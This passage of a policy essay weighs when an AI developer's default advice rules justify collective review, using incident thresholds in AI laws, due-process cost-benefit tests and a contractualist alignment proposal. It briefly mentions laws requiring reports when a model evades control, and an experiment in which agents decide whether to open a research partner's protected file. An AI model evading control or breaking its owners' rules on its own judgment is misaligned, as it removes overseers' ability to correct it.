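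Suppose a fault in an assistant's answers to people in crisis contributes to 60 deaths in a year, each after a separate conversation. The total is above 50, but each conversation is presumably its own incident. A lawyer could argue that releasing the faulty model was the single incident, since neither law defines "incident" on its own. But even if the deaths counted as one incident, the definition would probably exclude them because it doesn't cover bad advice. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

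Both laws cover some kinds of failure without a minimum number of victims. For example, a developer must report losing control of a model if this causes even one death or bodily injury. But neither law covers a default that does a little harm in each of a million ordinary conversations, so a developer who borrowed their threshold would miss it.

### What review costs and what it saves

A developer could also derive the threshold from the costs and benefits of review, as American courts do when they decide how much procedure somebody is owed. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the government could stop George Eldridge's disability benefits without a hearing beforehand, because a hearing afterwards was enough. Under the test it used, courts weigh how much the person stands to lose, how far extra procedure would reduce the risk of a mistake, and the government's interests,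 including the cost of the procedure. The judge and scholar Richard Posner, whom Citron cites, describes this as minimizing the combined cost of mistakes and of the procedures that prevent them.

The test works best when the cost of a procedure recurs with each case. Citron's example is *Goss v. Lopez*, in which the Court declined to require full hearings for nine students facing short suspensions. Nine hearings would not have been expensive, but schools would have had to hold one for every later suspension.

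Software reverses this pattern, so a court looking at a single case sees the whole cost of finding a fault but, as Citron puts it, only "a tiny fraction of its benefits". She proposes comparing that cost with the errors that fixing the fault would prevent in all future cases, discounted to present value.

The same problem arises in the inheritance example. Suppose the assistant's advice sometimes causes a family an avoidable loss of $1,000, such as an unnecessary fee, and that review would lower the chance of that loss by 0.1 percentage points. The expected gain from reviewing one conversation is 0.001 × $1,000, or $1. A human reviewer costs $20, so the review isn't worthwhile. Over 2 million conversations, however, the expected gain is $2 million, so one collective review costing $500,000 is worthwhile.

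The large number helps only because the cost of collective review is fixed. Having a person review every conversation would cost $40 million and still save only $2 million. Let q be the reduction in the chance of a loss, L the size of the loss, N the number of conversations, c the cost of reviewing one conversation and F the cost of reviewing the rule. Individual review of every conversation is worthwhile if NqL > Nc. N cancels, so scale makes no difference. Collective review is worthwhile if

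NqL > F, or equivalently N > F/(qL).

With these figures, the threshold is 500,000 conversations, but no single head count could suit every case. If the avoidable loss were $120,000 instead of $1,000, the threshold would be about 4,200. For the date format, where writing out the month saves an average of a twentieth of a cent per conversation, it would be a billion, the number of conversations the assistant holds in a year.

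The result for the original example is also fairly easy to reverse.

| Change to the example | Yearly gain | Yearly cost of collective review | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $500,000 | Yes |
| 300,000 conversations instead of 2 million | $300,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Avoidable loss of $200 instead of $1,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Chance of loss falls by 0.02 points instead of 0.1 | $400,000 | $500,000 | No |
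| Panel costs $3 million | $2 million | $3 million | No |
| New panel for each of four updates a year | $2 million | $2 million | Breaks even |

The last row is a reason to test each update on matched cases and call a new panel only if the assistant's behavior has changed.

Reviewing individual cases can also be worthwhile. A $20 review pays for itself if it cuts the chance of a $1,000 loss by more than 2 percentage points, which is likely when the assistant has already noticed something wrong. If the review lowers a disabled heir's chance of such a loss from 50 percent to 10 percent, the expected loss falls by $400. This supports counting at both levels, using a panel for the default and an individual reviewer for exceptions.

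All these figures depend on a guess about what a review will find. If the panel has only a one in five chance of finding the fault, the expected gain falls from $2 million to $400,000. The reserved conversations described earlier would improve the guess, but at $20 each, 10,000 of them would cost $200,000.

The guess may also be biased, because some victims are easier to notice than others. Citron observes that if a terrorist gets past the No Fly software, officials may well study the program and fix it, but if it flags a four-year-old child, they probably won't. An estimate based on known failures would undervalue a review that protected innocent travelers. Citron also expects the calculation to come out against opening up the No Fly system, because of the high cost of doing so and the government's interest in secrecy.

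### Choosing how to decide

The same weighing of benefits and drawbacks appears in a proposal for how AI systems should make moral decisions. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from the contractualist idea that an AI should do what the people affected would agree to in a fair negotiation. Such a negotiation is usually impractical, so they propose that the AI choose among approximations that take fewer resources. It can follow an existing rule, imagine everyone acting the same way, or simulate a bargain between the people involved. Actual bargaining among people, as in a legislature or a citizens' assembly, is closest to the ideal but usually takes the most resources.

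In their formula, the AI chooses the method m that maximizes the expected value of

(Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ) − C(m).

Each Δu is how much one of the n people gains from the arrangement the method produces, compared with having no agreement. C(m) measures the resources the method uses, including computing time and the effort of finding out what people want. A method that uses more resources is worthwhile if the information it provides improves the expected outcome by more than the increase in C(m).

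Multiplying the gains favors arrangements that benefit everybody. If two heirs gain 10 each, the product is 100. If one gains 19 and the other 2, the product is only 38, although the total has risen from 20 to 21. The dollar calculation adds losses together, so it would rank the second split higher. Before multiplication could be applied to real decisions, somebody would have to express the cost of a panel in the same units as the product of people's gains. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to state the problem.

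They also tested whether models could choose a suitable method, using 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a research partner who can't be reached. In half the cases, following the usual rule gave the right answer. In the other half, breaking it would benefit everyone involved.

Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones. Simulating a bargain gave nearly perfect answers to both but used the most computation. Models that first chose a method for each case fell in between, with high accuracy on the easy cases while using less computation. The researchers set the correct answers themselves by considering what the parties would agree to, which probably favored simulated bargaining.

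The models in the experiment didn't have the option of consulting real people. Levine and colleagues suggest that actual bargaining matters most in new situations that involve several parties and need a definite agreement, but they don't specify when it is worth the effort.

The answer depends heavily on whether we count a single conversation or every conversation the rule governs. An assistant comparing methods for one family will never choose a $500,000 panel over a simulated bargain that costs a few cents. But if the panel's decision guides 2 million conversations, the panel costs 25 cents per conversation, which is less than the expected gain of $1. Levine and colleagues allow people to bargain over rules for whole classes of cases, so their approach can accommodate this, but only if someone spreads the cost over every use of the rule. The developer can do this more easily than the assistant.

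### Legitimacy and delay

The calculation deals with avoidable mistakes, but the main choice about inheritances, between equal shares and division by need, only determines which heirs lose money. Needy heirs lose $60 billion a year under equal shares, and their siblings lose the same amount under division by need. Switching gains nothing in dollars, so by this calculation the developer would have no reason to ask a panel which is better. The calculation would also favor a small team of experts over a panel for finding the unnecessary fees, if the team could do it for $50,000.

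The reason for a panel is that heirs have a claim to some say in a rule that determines what they receive. A simulated bargain doesn't satisfy this claim, because it only predicts what the heirs would accept, and none of them has accepted anything. This makes legitimacy hard to value, and a developer who tries will probably undervalue it, since the company pays for the panel and the heirs bear the consequences of not having one.

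Delay is easier to measure. If the panel takes three months, the assistant has 500,000 more inheritance conversations under the old rule, and about 500 families each lose $1,000 that a reviewed rule would have saved them. The first year's gain falls to $1.5 million, which still exceeds the cost of the review. If the panel takes nine months, the gain is only $500,000 and the review barely pays for itself that year.

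Those 500 families don't benefit from the later improvement. The developer could stop giving inheritance advice until the panel decides, but then half a million families would go without help. A temporary precaution seems better, such as advising families to check with a professional before they sign anything. Such precautions matter most when the harm can't be undone.

Reviewing changes before release puts the burden of delay on the people a change would help. If OpenAI had delayed its improvements to ChatGPT's answers in suicidal crises by three months, people in danger would have kept getting the worse answers. American agencies can skip notice and comment when they have good cause, and a developer could similarly release an urgent fix and have the panel review it afterwards. To stop the developer from calling every update urgent, the fix could expire after 90 days unless the panel approved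 it.
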